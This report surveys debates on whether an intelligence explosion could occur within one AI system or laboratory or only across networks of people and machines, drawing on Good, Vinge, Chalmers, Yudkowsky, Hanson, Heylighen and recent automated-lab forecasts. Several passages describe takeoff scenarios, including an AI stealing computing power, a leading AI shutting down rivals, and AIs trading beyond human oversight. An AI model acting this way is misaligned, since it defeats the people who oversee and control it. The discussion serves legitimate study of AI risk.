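# Can a singularity happen inside machine intelligence alone? Takeoff in single AI systems and takeoff in whole societies

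## What a singularity is, and what "narrow", "micro" and "macro" mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology or intelligence grows so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Most writers who expect one think it will begin when machines become good enough at designing machines to speed up their own improvement. They disagree about how much of the world has to take part. Some hold that one AI system, or one laboratory with its machines, could improve itself this way on its own, while others hold that only something much larger could, such as a worldwide network of people and computers or the whole economy.

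The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated this argument more rigorously. Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, so a machine could meet it and still fall well short of what a million people achieve together. Much of the later dispute is about this difference.

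The word "singularity" came from a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes Ulam's account, in which technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". On Vinge's reading, von Neumann meant normal technical progress, which is the work of a whole civilisation. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, instead made superhuman intelligence central to the idea. Without it, he expected only a glut of new technology that society would never properly absorb.

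Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology might improve the human brain.

Only the computer that wakes up matches the machine Good described. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He thought that, of all the projects he recommended, using the internet as a joint tool of people and machines was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else. This early idea resembles what Francis Heylighen calls the global brain, the intelligence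 spread over all the people and machines that the internet connects. Both sides of the present dispute can therefore cite Vinge's essay in support.

Current usage is looser. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said the world is in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it is standing in the foothills. Axios used the word to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it more strictly, as an unprecedented break in human history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than humans. A year of very fast AI-assisted research could meet Axios's definition but not Transpolitica's, so a claim that the singularity has arrived means little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

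"Recursive self-improvement", a loop in which each improvement raises the capacity to make the next, is also a broad term. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to cases where people still do almost all the work and to cases where AI does all of it. He includes an AI system that edits its own files, one that builds a new successor, and loops whose gains soon fade. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and it may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

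### Place, breadth and shape

Debates about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, mix up three questions: where the improvement loop closes, how broad the resulting skill is, and what shape the growth takes.

A loop closes at the smallest unit that contains everything the next improvement needs. If a program can rewrite itself into a better program without outside help, the loop closes inside that program. If the program also needs researchers to choose experiments and chips to run them on, the loop closes at the laboratory. If the next step needs better chips, the unit must include the chip industry, and if it also needs power stations and paying customers, the unit is close to the whole economy. The unit can also change with the length of time considered. A laboratory might improve its software for some months on the chips it already owns and still depend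 on new factories over ten years.

The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, calls the small end of this scale a "local" explosion. In his description, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a single AI system and a small supporting team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in software architecture and apply it to the system. The leading laboratories of 2026 fit this description only in part. Each is a single organisation, but the computing infrastructure behind a frontier model is enormous, and in August 2026 people still oversaw it, chose the research goals and validated the results, as Axios noted. An explosion inside one of these laboratories would be local because one organisation would contain it, but it would not start from tiny resources.

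The loop also closes in a different place from where people feel its effects. Axios adds that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must redesign their work and governments must build expertise. Slow change in offices and hospitals is therefore weak evidence against a fast loop in a laboratory.

Breadth of skill is a separate matter, and the standard example of a narrow system is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. As Scientific American recounted in 2026, AlphaGo Zero used no data from human games. It played itself millions of times, and within days it could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. Each stronger version gave the next a stronger opponent to learn from, so each improvement helped produce the next, but only at one board game and through a learning procedure that people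 had written and the program never altered. Good's machine is at the other end of the scale, since it surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design.

In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant, as in a savings account at a fixed rate of interest. When the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is usually faster than exponential, and whether it leads to a singularity depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Suppose that the ability of an AI system doubles in one year, then in half a year, then in a quarter of a year, and so on. Those intervals add up to two years, so ability passes every finite level before the two years are over, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Now suppose that the successive doublings take one year, a half, a third, a quarter, and so on. That sum has no upper limit, so ability stays finite on every date,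 although it eventually exceeds every exponential curve. Ord argues that models borrowed from economics have tended to overlook this intermediate kind of growth and to treat everything faster than exponential as heading for a singularity.

The best-known historical example of growth towards infinity is human population. Ord reports that the economist Michael Kremer studied the last million years and found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. When the population was twice as large, it grew twice as fast in percentage terms, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before. Growth that continued this way would reach infinity on a finite date. No population reaches infinity, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects machine intelligence to do so. The claim is that such a curve may fit a long stretch of the rise better than an exponential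 does, until some limit takes over.

Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), points out that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so no date on it is special. Someone who predicts only exponential growth therefore has to explain what else makes the period a break with the past.

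### The micro and macro levels

At the micro level, the self-improving unit is one AI system or one laboratory with its machines. At the macro level, it is a large collective, such as the economy or a worldwide network of people and machines. The two words describe size, as they do in microeconomics and macroeconomics, and do not come from a founding text on the singularity. The debate has several older pairs of terms for roughly the same contrast, but all of them mix the size of the unit with something else.

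The most common terms are "hard" and "soft" takeoff. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), defines a hard takeoff as a rapid rise to superintelligence by one computer, or one group of computers, without outside help. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms society as a whole in a more distributed and continuous way. Each definition combines where a takeoff happens with how fast it is, so hard means micro and fast, and soft means macro and gradual. This leaves mixed cases without a name, such as one Tomasik describes while arguing for the soft view. Governments might take over AI research and keep it secret, as with the Manhattan Project, but researchers would still add abilities in small steps. Growth would then be gradual but confined to a single project.

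Tomasik also doubts that duration is the best way to divide the scenarios. For practical purposes, it matters more whether a few developers or society at large will control the outcome. This question is close to the question of level, but the two can have different answers. A whole economy might do the improving while one company owned the part that everyone else depended on.

The terms "fast" and "slow" cause more confusion. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, which futurists call fast, with a continuous acceleration spread over the broader economy "or a large firm", which they call slow. A slow takeoff in this sense could happen entirely inside one company, at the micro level. It could also be short. A LessWrong contributor objects, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that people use "slow"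 to mean smooth, and weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average than abrupt ones. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* divides the subject into speed, continuity, homogeneity (how alike the AI systems are) and polarity (whether one power or several come out ahead), but none of these specifies the size of the unit that improves itself.

The nearest match to "micro" and "macro" is the pair "individual or collective takeoff" in the title of Sotala (2017), a post in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Sotala discusses the case for collective takeoff, which rests on the observation that one person can do little without other people's knowledge and tools. A collective takeoff need not be soft, as one scenario in the post shows. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall expected that a single AI would do best to specialise and trade with the rest of the economy. Once enough AIs were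 networked together, though, they could share insights with one another much faster than with people. Hall imagined such a community growing from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. The AIs might come to trade only among themselves, because people would be too slow to deal with. Hall's takeoff is collective and worldwide, but also fast and beyond human oversight, so neither "hard" nor "soft" in Tomasik's sense describes it.

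A takeoff can also be both centralised and distributed. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) takes as its default scenario a society of interacting intelligent agents in a virtual world, where competition for computing resources produces ever more intelligent agents. It contrasts this with a world that has a single inhabitant or a tightly controlled society. The society of agents is distributed because no one agent directs it. But it runs entirely on computers, and if one company owned those computers, the takeoff would be distributed among the agents and centralised in ownership.

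*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) separates a technological singularity, a threshold in the development of AI, from a social singularity, a break in social life caused by the expectation of that threshold. Mass movements against AI, or a conflict between states that fear losing the race, could bring on a social singularity before any machine had improved itself much. The two terms resemble micro and macro but mean something different. Society is part of what improves in a macro-level takeoff, whereas in Jedlička's account it reacts to the technology and may slow, redirect or reverse it. Jedlička therefore criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI reaches the singularity by itself. The model assumes that nothing outside AI disturbs it except limited resources. The same objection applies to micro-level accounts, because a government could close even a laboratory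 that contains every ingredient its loop needs.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

A "narrow" singularity can mean two things. In AI research, a narrow system is normally one that does one thing well, such as AlphaGo Zero. In this sense, a takeoff is narrow in skill if it makes machines superhuman in one or a few fields and leaves them ordinary elsewhere. "Narrow" can also mean that the takeoff happens among machines alone, with no essential part for people or the wider economy. This report calls such a takeoff narrow in scope.

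Scope and skill vary independently. Hall's community of AIs would be narrow in scope but very broad in skill, since it could do all the mental work of an economy. A laboratory whose researchers and AI agents together became superhuman only at writing software would be narrow in skill but not in scope, because the researchers would still be doing necessary work.

Scope also differs from level. A laboratory that can't run without its human staff is still a micro-level unit, and a worldwide population of AIs is macro-level even if no humans take part. Sorting the examples by scope and level gives four cases.

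| | One system or laboratory (micro level) | A large collective (macro level) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines alone (narrow in scope) | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Hall's trading AIs, as Sotala describes them; Hutter's society of agents |
| People or the wider economy essential | A laboratory where people still set goals and check results, as in the Axios report | Vinge's awakened network with its users; Tomasik's soft takeoff |

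Much of the debate over takeoff sets the top-left case in this table against the bottom-right and ignores the other two. For instance, an argument that a lone machine cannot outgrow human society may not apply to Hall's AIs, which have a society of their own. Evidence that laboratories still need their researchers counts against a takeoff among machines alone, but has little bearing on whether a laboratory of people and machines could pull far ahead of everyone else.

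Can machines take off without the rest of society, and can a takeoff stay within one field of skill? The two questions are related. If great skill at programming and mathematics does not carry over to building chip factories, a laboratory could own the best research software in the world and still have to wait for other people to make its hardware. If it does carry over, the machines might eventually do that work themselves, and a takeoff that began in one field could spread to other fields and to the rest of society.

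## The view that one AI system or laboratory can take off alone

The case for a takeoff inside one machine starts from Good's argument, which Chalmers set out premise by premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave reasons to expect that self-improvement would bring large gains and that one project would keep them. The current version of the case retains much of this reasoning, but it replaces the program rewriting its own code with a company that runs a very large number of AI systems as researchers.

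### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
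3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a more cautious timeline than most advocates of the singularity give. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their existing ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a government ban, or a machine whose goals don't include building a successor. The definition has to be this narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity.

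Premise 1 rests on the assumption that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The dispute about levels concerns what happens after machines reach human level, so it hardly affects this premise.

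Premise 2 assumes that people will create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same weakness, because making an accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. Developers chose machine learning, which has proved highly extendible so far.

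Premise 3 asserts the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers supports it with a proof by induction. The proof assumes that the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, and that any system that exceeds its creator by at least that amount can build a successor that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same amount. After enough steps, the chain of successors passes any given level of intelligence. The proof depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

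How far intelligence can rise depends on whether this thesis holds. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system and for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects even this as a scientifically implausible assumption about growth.

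The argument also works if intelligence is not a single measurable thing. Chalmers replaces intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where a system with more of it can build systems with more still. This capacity must also improve other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, or at least the ability to build systems that have them. An explosion could therefore fail because no capacity amplifies itself for long, because the one that does doesn't improve the other abilities, or because somebody stops the process. Chalmers considers the last most likely, and expects the obstacle to be a lack of will more than a lack of means.

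The argument includes no premise about how large the self-improving unit is. An AI+, like Good's machine, only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent individual, so if a thousand researchers built it, it could still be a worse designer than the thousand together. It would then not have surpassed its creator, and the induction could not start. Chalmers treats it as true by definition that if there is an AI+, there is a machine more intelligent than its creator. That holds if the creator is one person, but it is a further and quite large assumption if the creator is a laboratory or a whole research field.

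### Chalmers's reply to the critics

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries, several of which questioned whether an AI could take off using only its own resources. Heylighen, for example, feared that AI would lack the body that human intelligence depends on, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers answered that AI can have both. Engineers could give it a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a physical and cultural environment along with the brain.

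This reply keeps the conclusion by counting a group of AIs as a single system. An AI that needs colleagues and a culture is no longer a lone machine, even if the colleagues are also machines and the culture runs in the same data centre. The remaining claim is that machines could take off without people, which is different from saying that one machine could do so by itself.

In a more formal objection, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, because computability theory proves that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a superintelligence could belong to it as well. The theorem also applies only to a system limited to its internal resources and to digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could observe and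 manipulate physical processes might use them to assemble a machine that no program could produce by computation alone. This defence, like the earlier one, depends on giving the system access to the outside world.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit, and that no method can be extended indefinitely. Chalmers agreed that one method would probably not lead all the way from AI to AI++, but expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. Even if machines were already close to the best possible algorithms, most of the further gains might come from greater speed and numbers. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. This also helps answer the problem of the thousand researchers, because copies of a machine might outnumber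 a laboratory's researchers even if the machine could not out-think them.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it. A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley had come closer to addressing it by parodying Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher is also better at teaching teachers, and so could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion." Chalmers suggested that the limits of the human brain would cause diminishing returns in teaching, while a defender of Good could say that AI design is different. The defender would need some evidence about AI design to support this, which Yudkowsky tried to find.

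### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restates the question as one about investment. An AI can use its thinking to acquire more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which increase the thinking it can put into further improvements. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive reinvestment and asks how large the returns are.

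The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, serves as the illustration. Each neutron in it produced an average of *k* new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. Such a reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if *k* is above one. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. This was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been just under one. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on the time between generations of neutrons as well as on *k*, the return on each neutron.

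Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI in these terms. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one, because each small gain in performance takes a huge increase in computing power. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, and AI speeds up the world economy without any single system mattering much. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one and the generation time is short. The AI gets its gains from better code and from computing power it can rent or steal immediately, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories, which would correspond to the late neutrons.

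The reasons for expecting an explosion go back to a 2008 exchange of blog posts between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff. His central argument is that all progress so far has come from a designer that stayed roughly the same. Natural selection improved brains, which did not improve natural selection in turn. People then used brains of roughly fixed design to build science and technology, and even so, progress was roughly exponential.

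A self-improving AI would close this loop. In the simplest case, a designer working at a constant rate *m* produces total improvements of *y* = *mt* after time *t*. If the rate instead grows in proportion to what the designer has already produced, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially, like a bond whose interest is reinvested rather than spent. Since technology already grows exponentially with unimproved researchers, Yudkowsky expected even faster growth once the researchers improved too.

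The self-improvement loop can also stop soon after it starts. A compiler that makes programs run faster can be applied to itself, but it gains speed only once. The program Eurisko improved some of its own rules of thumb and used them to improve a few others before the process stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall like these programs or improve explosively, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength to cancel the acceleration.

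The argument that steady progress would require a coincidence applies only when the AI does most of the work of improving itself, not while people supply most of the effort. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to the level of an average human, but he called this less likely and said it would count somewhat against his theory. He ruled out smooth progress continuing past the cleverest humans without an explosion. Language models have so far followed the programmer-driven path. It is hard to say whether they have passed the point at which Yudkowsky expected an explosion, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

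### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence yields large returns is human evolution. Over around five million years, the human lineage evolved a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that each gain in intelligence did not require ten times the effort of the one before.

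Yudkowsky also draws on the growth of the human brain. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that made it more efficient could have let it shrink and do the same work with less energy, but brains grew instead. He infers that better mental algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. In AI, software and hardware would likewise raise each other's value. An AI could also expand much faster than brains did. The 2008 posts contrast a fivefold increase in brain size over five million years with a program spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

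Yudkowsky points out in the posts that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that ten programmers with one year's experience do not replace one with ten years' experience. On this view, a single large mind would be much more powerful than many small ones exchanging words. He also mentions Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote with the help of several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves, so the crowd's brainpower had combined very inefficiently. But the crowd also played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, which counts against the view that groups add little.

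Yudkowsky sets out at length a serious objection to the chimpanzee comparison. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. Perhaps the moon landing depended less on the individual brain than on language, writing and large populations. If so, the great leap came from crossing a threshold into shared, accumulating knowledge, and a cleverer machine could not repeat it because humans have already crossed that threshold.

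Yudkowsky answers that such a young species is unlikely to be 99% of the way across. Machines might, for instance, copy whole skills to one another, where people can only describe theirs. This is a reasonable guess, but Yudkowsky admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such one-time gains. However, machines that pull ahead by copying skills to one another do so as a group, so if sharing made humans powerful, the comparison favours a society of machines over a single one.

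An explosion could start with an AI well below the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human minds, so an AI might improve itself by making many mediocre changes very quickly. Yudkowsky's practical upper limit for the starting point is an AI that equals the mathematician John von Neumann at computer science but works faster and in parallel. Such a machine might be brilliant at designing AI and poor at persuading people, so Yudkowsky's takeoff could begin in one field of skill, though it would then spread to others.

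### Why one project would keep the gains

Large returns alone do not make a takeoff local, because useful knowledge usually spreads. In 2013, China's economy was growing faster than Australia's partly because China could cheaply import what richer countries had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further and further behind early humans because none of the genetic improvements in human brains could pass into the chimpanzee gene pool.

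In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that one AI's improvements, like genes, would be hard to transfer to other AIs. The AI programs of the time had such varied designs that they could not exchange what they had learned. Even two identical programs that learned the concept of an apple separately would store it in incompatible forms. It was easier to train a new program on the raw data than to transplant another program's knowledge. Changes to the code would be just as hard to transfer. He therefore expected a project that improved its own AI to keep the improvement, and any later gains built on it, to itself. Hanson instead expected a whole economy of AIs to trade improvements.

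The other reason is speed. If growth becomes very steep towards the end, a rival seven days behind may be unable to catch up. Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example is a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. A competitor is unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds. The leading AI could then restrict its rivals or shut them down.

Some of these reasons have held up better than others. By 2013, Yudkowsky had partly conceded the argument about sharing, because open-source chess programs had improved faster by borrowing from one another. That argument is even weaker today, because most large language models are variants of one basic design, the transformer, and ideas move between companies through published papers and staff who change jobs. A company can still keep its trained models, data centres and most recent discoveries to itself.

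The argument from speed remains, but it depends on the answer to the earlier question. Yudkowsky acknowledges that large enough returns would make a takeoff local whatever else was true, and he gives this as the main reason to expect a local takeoff. Someone who expects a takeoff to last several years therefore needs another reason to think that one project will keep its lead.

### The automated laboratory

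The present version of the view starts from ordinary AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from a careers-advice organisation, describes a process in which AI gradually takes over the jobs of the company's research staff. It begins with the work of junior engineers and moves up to that of the best researchers, who need hardly any human direction. The loop has four steps:

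1. AI systems write the code for experiments and training runs.
2. They plan the experiments, run them and interpret the results.
3. The company uses the results to build models that are more capable and cheaper to run.
4. The same chips can now run more of these AI researchers, or faster ones, and they begin again at step 1.

An "AI researcher" here is one running copy of a model, and the number of copies matters as much as how capable each one is. 80,000 Hours calculates that if models could do the work of mid-level engineers, existing data centres could run enough copies to match millions of engineers. Fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, so each would have the equivalent of at least a hundred assistants.

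Whether the loop can sustain itself depends mainly on the returns to research. If doubling the research effort makes the algorithms at least twice as good, with the number of chips fixed, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then double the quality of the algorithms again. 80,000 Hours considers the available estimates uncertain but thinks there is a good chance that the returns are high enough.

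The best-known estimate of the result comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. In March 2025, he thought the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. The number of models that a given set of chips can run has recently grown more than threefold a year. Three years of such growth is a factor of about 27, so compressing it into one year would turn 10 million AI researchers into 270 million. They would also be more capable, because three years of progress is more than separated GPT-4 from GPT-5.

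The most detailed story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published in April 2025. It explores what might happen if a company built an automated coder in 2027. 80,000 Hours uses it as the standard example of a "faster" takeoff, in which an intelligence explosion lasts three to twelve months while life outside the laboratory looks much the same. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect this tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, while economists tend to expect a slower acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots.

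Some people predict an intelligence explosion without predicting that it will happen inside a single laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It counts the research effort of all the world's AI systems and relies on a growing supply of chips. The heads of AI companies who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close were not necessarily predicting a loop inside one company either.

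80,000 Hours also reports that experts disagree. They give the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct, but see only a 10% chance that AI will become vastly more capable than humans within two years of reaching general human ability. The author thinks 10% is too low.

### What the laboratory version keeps and drops

The laboratory version keeps the proportionality thesis but measures it differently. Chalmers asked whether a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent successor, while Davidson and others ask how much algorithms improve when research effort doubles. Economists already study similar questions, so past data exist, but the data come from human researchers and may not apply to machines.

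It also keeps the assumption that a self-amplifying skill brings other skills with it. 80,000 Hours notes that coding and AI research suit current models because the work is virtual and its results are relatively easy to measure. Most other work lacks these features. If the loop produced excellent AI researchers that could do little else, the takeoff would be limited to a narrow set of skills, and the company would gain less than the scenario predicts.

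In Chalmers's argument, the explosion starts from a machine cleverer than any person, but millions of competent AI engineers could start the laboratory's loop. This at least partly repairs the gap in the induction, because it compares one group with another. The fleet of AI researchers replaces the whole research staff, so it does not have to beat the cleverest individual. The repair is still incomplete because a laboratory also uses ideas from the rest of the field, which the fleet would have to replace or keep importing.

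This view also no longer assumes a single mind, so it loses some of Yudkowsky's reasoning. If ten inexperienced programmers cannot replace one experienced programmer, a million mediocre AI engineers may produce much less than a million times the output of one. 80,000 Hours replies that AI workers could share whatever one copy learns, and that a company could fill every post with copies of the best worker for it, which might make them a far better team than people could be. But this argument is about how well a group works together, which is the strong point of the case for collective takeoff.

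An AI no longer needs to understand its own mind to build a better one. Yudkowsky thought that growth would be fastest once an AI could do AI theory and rewrite its own design. AI systems working as a laboratory's researchers can train a successor and test whether it works better, much as human researchers do, without fully understanding either system. Chalmers made a similar point in 2012 against the engineer Igor Aleksander, who argued that building a superhuman mind would require complete self-knowledge.

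Few people now expect an explosion overnight, according to 80,000 Hours, because experiments and training runs take time. Acting on the physical world takes time too. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to predict the structure of proteins, ordered custom-made ones from commercial laboratories by email and used them to build microscopic factories. If thought alone could solve the prediction problem, he wrote, such technology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved it, and no such factories have followed. AlphaFold is a specialised tool with no plans of its own, so its success does not refute the whole scenario, but it does suggest that turning such knowledge into working technology takes more than Yudkowsky allowed. The version in which a laboratory takes off relies instead on chip plants and robots, which take much longer to build.

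### Is a laboratory a closed system?

Buying chips, electricity and data from outside does not by itself rule out a takeoff within one company. Yudkowsky's AI could rent computing power, and Fermi's chain reaction took place inside his reactor even though other people had supplied the uranium and graphite. Whether a company can take off alone depends on whether its outside supplies have to grow or improve before the next turn of the loop can happen.

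This test applies to data as well as chips. A model that learns from programs it has written and run itself stays inside the loop, but one that needs a steady supply of new human work depends on the people who produce it. Over longer periods, money also matters. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Their growth has depended on customers and investors as well as researchers.

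MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures give a rough idea of how much recent growth came from outside the laboratory. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, because models become roughly ten times more efficient to run and the supply of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold. The tenfold gain combines a 4.5-fold annual increase in the computing power used for training with a threefold improvement in algorithms. The increases in computing power for training and for running models multiply to about elevenfold. A laboratory that could get no more computing power would lose that growth and keep the threefold gain from algorithms, or about ninefold if it also counted improvements made after the main training run.

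Those figures describe laboratories where people did nearly all the research. Automated researchers might improve algorithms much faster than threefold a year, or they might be unable to test their ideas without more chips. A laboratory can therefore count as a closed system only while it can keep improving its algorithms with the hardware it has.

80,000 Hours thinks the algorithmic loop would probably peter out quite quickly as improvements became harder to find, and that loops running through chip factories and robots would take over. On this account, the takeoff would be at the micro level for some months and then at the macro level for years.

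## The view that only networks of people and machines can take off

Besides chips, electricity and data, a self-improving machine may need contact with a world that can correct it. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, argues that every such machine needs this contact. Because people already have it, he concludes that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network that includes them. The roboticist Tony Prescott and the sociologist James Evans have since reached similar conclusions, Prescott by asking what AI should be compared with and Evans by looking at how intelligence grew in the past.

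### The brain in a vat

Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) is one of the commentaries on Chalmers's argument. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment about a brain that scientists keep alive in a tank. The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is continuous adaptation to a world. An intelligent agent senses a situation, acts on it, notices the result and corrects itself.
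2. A program sealed inside a computer cannot do this. It has no sensors to learn about the world, no effectors (such as hands or motors) to change it, and no values of its own that make one result better than another.
3. Such a program can only go on processing its own output, so its self-improvement settles at a fixed point, a state that further processing leaves unchanged.
4. Superhuman intelligence must therefore arise across people and machines together. People bring rich senses, skilled bodies and values, and machines add speed and memory.

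Values are especially relevant to self-improvement. Evolution gave animals hunger and pain, which roughly indicate whether things are going well. A program that rewrites itself without any such standard cannot tell whether a change is an improvement. Chalmers found this point intriguing, but replied that Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values need a rich environment, so an AI in a rich environment could have them.

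The same reply creates a problem for step 4. If a sealed program stalls because it has no sensors or motors, engineers can add some, and the result might be an automated laboratory in which people play no essential part. Heylighen therefore also has to assume that machines will not match the flow of information between a human body and its surroundings. That assumption was reasonable in 2012, but advances in engineering could make it false. The argument is also weaker against an AI company than against a lone program, because a company runs experiments and receives complaints from customers.

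### Repeated square roots

Heylighen illustrates step 3 with repeated square roots. Starting from 100, the numbers run 10, 3.16, 1.78 and so on towards 1, and any other positive starting number also leads to 1. A program that keeps using its own output as input might settle down in the same way.

Whether it does depends on the rule. Repeated squaring from the same starting number grows without limit.

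| Step | Square roots from 100 | Square roots from 0.01 | Squares from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 100 million |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.562 | 10 thousand trillion |
| Tends towards | 1 | 1 | infinity |

Taking a square root halves a number's logarithm, while squaring doubles it. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor makes the same distinction between a process in which each step passes on less than it receives and one in which each step passes on more. The square-root example shows that a self-improving loop can stall. To show that it must, Heylighen would need evidence that self-improvement behaves more like taking roots than like squaring.

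Chalmers's proof has the opposite problem because it assumes a minimum gain at every step, which rules out the square-root pattern by definition. Neither the proof nor the example shows which pattern a real system would follow.

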